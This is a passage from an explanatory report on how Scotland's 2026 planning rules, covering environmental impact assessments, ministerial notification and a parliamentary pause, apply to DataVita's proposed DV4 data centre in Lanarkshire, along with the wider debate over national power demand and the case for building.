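An environmental impact assessment (EIA) assesses a scheme's likely significant effects on matters such as air, soil, wildlife, health and the climate. Some developments, including nuclear power stations and steelworks, always need one. Until September 2026 data centres did not, so councils decided case by case whether to require one.

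By December 2025, Action to Protect Rural Scotland had found five data centre proposals that councils had screened to decide whether they needed an environmental impact assessment (EIA). Councils required an EIA for only one. North Lanarkshire Council, for example, did not require one for Apatura's 550 MW data centre at Ravenscraig, which is larger than DataVita's whole plan.

Richard Lochhead, then business minister, defended the system in autumn 2025. He said that NPF4 already made a data centre's potential impacts an important part of any planning decision, and that every application received a site-specific assessment. Even without an EIA, councils receive separate reports on noise, traffic and air quality. An EIA adds a legal duty to consider the effects together, including those of other projects nearby.

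By August 2026, ministers had begun to overrule councils. On the day Goodlad recalled the Edinburgh appeal, she also ordered environmental impact assessments for a 200 MW scheme on the edge of the city, which the council had excused from needing one, and for a scheme at Auchtertool in Fife.

DV4 seems to have come with an environmental assessment. Data Centre Review reports that APRS found it "totally inadequate", but does not specify what was missing or whether the document was a formal EIA. More generally, the charity wants analysis of data centres' combined effect on the grid, energy prices and climate targets, which a developer assessing a single building is unlikely to provide.

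DataVita does not appear to have answered this criticism directly. In its announcement of the application, it pointed to the lower roof, the equipment moved away from homes, the new hedgerow and the sealed cooling system. These are improvements for neighbours, but they do not deal with the emissions from grid electricity on calm days, which are likely to be DV4's largest effect on the climate.

### Which of the new rules apply to DV4

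| Change | Date | Does it apply to DV4? |
|---|---|---|
| Councils must notify ministers of applications above 50 MW | In force 17 August 2026 | Yes |
| EIA required above 50 MW | In force 17 September 2026 | The minister said it covers existing applications, but the text reportedly covers only new ones |
| No decisions until national guidance is complete | Parliamentary vote, 16 September 2026 | Not legally binding |
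| National planning guidance | Promised by the end of 2026 | Yes, if it comes out before the decision |

The Scottish Government's *Planning* (2026) requires councils to notify ministers of applications for data centres above a power threshold, including applications for permission in principle. A council must send ministers the application and any EIA documents within seven days of validating the application. The threshold applies to the total electrical power available to the data centre, so DV4 is well over it whether its reported 120 MW is for the whole site or the computers alone. DV1, at 40 MW, would fall below it even after the expansion. A campus of several smaller buildings might therefore avoid the rule if councils treated each building as a separate data centre.

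Notification means that ministers should have known about DV4 since September and have had time to call it in. It does not move the decision to them, and Stewart (2026), a planning lawyer writing for techUK, stresses in *Scotland's new data centre planning direction* that it is not a moratorium.

The EIA rule is harder to apply to DV4's application, which was about two weeks old when the rule took effect. The Scottish Government's *Direction for new data centres* (2026) announced on 16 September that "all new data centres" above 50 MW would need an EIA, and Business Quarter's *Scotland pauses hyperscale data centre decisions* (2026) gives the start date as 17 September. According to Stop Climate Chaos Scotland, Goodlad told the Scottish Parliament that the rule covered existing applications. The group found that the text referred only to new ones and asked her to confirm her answer in writing.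 In *Progress on Data Centres in Scotland, but more work remains* (2026), the Labour MP Scott Arthur wrote that the government had confirmed the rule for "all new and existing" applications.

If the coalition describes the rule's wording accurately, the rule probably doesn't cover DV4. Ministers could still order an EIA for DV4 alone, as they did in Fife and Edinburgh, so the gap matters only if they choose not to. If the existing document is a formal EIA, the council can move on to judging whether it is good enough.

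The pause came from a debate that the Scottish Greens called on 16 September. MSPs replaced the party's call for a moratorium with a longer text, which Jones reproduces in *Parliament votes to pause data centre applications until guidance is in place* (2026). In it, they asked for national guidance within 12 months and "no decisions on planning or consenting" before that guidance. The SNP, Labour and the Liberal Democrats voted for the text, the Conservatives and Reform UK voted against it, and the Greens abstained, according to Friends of the Earth Scotland's *Making sense of the Scottish Parliament vote on data centres* (2026). Goodlad promised the guidance by the end of the year.

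Such a vote expresses Parliament's opinion but does not stop a council from deciding. Friends of the Earth Scotland reports that ministers repeatedly called approvals before Christmas "unlikely" but refused to use their powers to rule them out. Stop Climate Chaos Scotland concluded that the pause seemed to rest on voluntary agreement between developers and councils. The developer's agreement matters because, under planning law, a council that waits past the four months it has to decide without that agreement gives the developer a right to appeal and could lose control of the decision.

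Ministers could model a stronger data centre rule on their controls for new coal mines and fracking. They have a policy of "no support" for both, and councils must notify them before granting permission for either, as SPICe Spotlight explains. Ministers can then call in the application and refuse it. Under the data centre rule, councils must notify ministers when an application arrives rather than when they are about to approve it, and ministers have no policy of refusing data centres.

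The pause may cause DV4 little difficulty. Four months from the start of September is early January 2027, just after the guidance is due. On 2 December, however, Scottish Legal News' *Holyrood committee sets out concerns over data centres* described the guidance as yet to come. If it is delayed into the new year, DataVita will have to choose between waiting and pressing for a decision.

The content of the guidance could matter more than its date. Arthur expects it to define a green data centre. A definition based on yearly certificates would suit DV4 as it stands. One that required renewable power hour by hour, or ruled out sites in the green belt, would make the rest of the Lanarkshire plan much harder to approve.

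### Scotland's total demand

The campaigners' case starts with how much power the proposed data centres would need. In December 2025, APRS totalled the proposals it had found on councils' planning websites. With one late addition, they came to between 4,749 and 5,249 MW, more than Scotland's winter peak demand of just over 4,000 MW. By July 2026, the Scottish Greens had counted 24 proposals needing up to 6,000 MW, about one and a half times the peak. Estimates of the total capacity of Scotland's data centres in 2024 range from 10 to 30 MW.

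Data centres rarely run at full power, so these totals overstate the likely demand. But even at 75% of full load, 6,000 MW of data centres would draw 4,500 MW around the clock. Over a year they would use about 39 million MWh, equal to 76% of the electricity Scotland generated in 2024.

The projects of definite size on APRS's list totalled 4,317 MW, of which 1,490 MW was in the North Lanarkshire council area. DataVita's DV1 expansion accounted for only 40 MW of that, though APRS noted that up to 450 MW was expected on the site in future. The rest of the 1,490 MW came from Ravenscraig and two other sites.

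Campaigners argue from these figures that no council can sensibly judge one application by itself, because twenty councils could each approve a scheme that looked acceptable and the combined demand would still overwhelm the grid. Stop Climate Chaos Scotland adds in its briefing for a moratorium, *Hyperscale AI data centres* (2026), that the government's draft plan for cutting emissions omits hyperscale sites. The coalition also fears pollution from backup generators and higher bills, and reports that 12 of 16 proposals are on greenfield or green belt land.

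In the summer, the governing SNP also passed a motion for a pause, citing the same comparison with peak demand, according to CMS's *Scotland’s AI data centre ambitions face potential pause* (2026). A party motion does not bind ministers, but the SNP's MSPs voted for the September text a few weeks later.

The evidence on bills is less clear. APRS points to Ireland, where it says household electricity prices could rise by 8% to 21% over five years while data centres pay less. Ireland's data centres used a fifth of its electricity in 2023. In Scotland, the first few hundred megawatts of new demand could use surplus wind power, but less would be left for each further scheme, and there would not be enough for 6,000 MW.

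### The case for building

Danny Quinn, DataVita's managing director, said when the company applied for DV4 that there had been a lot of speculation about data centres in Scotland and that "the vast majority of it will never be built". He contrasted this with DataVita's ten years of running data centres there with a Scottish team.

He is probably right about most of the proposals. Two developers, Apatura and ILI Group, accounted for 89% of the capacity in APRS's list among proposals with a definite size, and they had not submitted planning applications for many of their schemes. The UK government also believes that the queue for grid connections contains projects that nobody will build. DataVita, however, has a working data centre, a second under construction and a tenant for both.

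But the argument does not resolve the campaigners' concern. If developers built only a quarter of the 6,000 MW, the new sites would still need 1,500 MW, more than a third of Scotland's current peak demand. Councils also cannot tell in advance which schemes will fail. Quinn's point applies to much of DataVita's own plan too, because the company has applied for only one building since the growth zone was announced.

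Scottish ministers have supported green data centres since 2021 for their economic benefits, and repeated that support in their 2026 AI strategy. Goodlad says the government must balance "the economic and employment interests" against energy, climate and community goals. She presented the EIA rule partly as a way to help developers, because they would all face the same requirement from the start. In the text they agreed in September, MSPs also credited Scotland with "great strengths in data science and energy" and called for an industrial strategy to bring in jobs and wages.

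Lawyers who advise the industry are mainly worried about uncertainty. CMS warns that a pause could delay any project without planning permission, and tells investors to check planning, grid and energy risks much earlier. DV4 is exposed to this uncertainty because DataVita has to raise about £850 million for a building whose consent depends on guidance that nobody outside government has seen.

The two sides agree on more than the protests suggest. The Greens call data centres "an essential part of modern infrastructure", within limits, and Stop Climate Chaos Scotland accepts the need for those that serve universities, banks and public bodies. Ministers accept that the largest ones need national rules. The two sides disagree mainly over whether to approve any more before those rules exist, and whether Scotland should limit the total.

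Opposition to individual schemes has continued through the autumn. On 30 November, the Scottish Greens reported 17,300 objections to a scheme at Chapelcross (*17,300 object to world's largest data centre in Dumfries and Galloway*, 2026). No comparable count for DV4 appears to be public.

Two days later, the Scottish Parliament's Climate Action Committee sent ministers its first findings, after six evidence sessions. Witnesses had complained that some applicants would not say what their data centres were for, and might not be the companies that eventually ran them. DataVita can reasonably say that it operates the data centres it builds, but it has not named a customer for DV4. The committee plans to return to the subject in early 2027, and the council may have made its decision by then.
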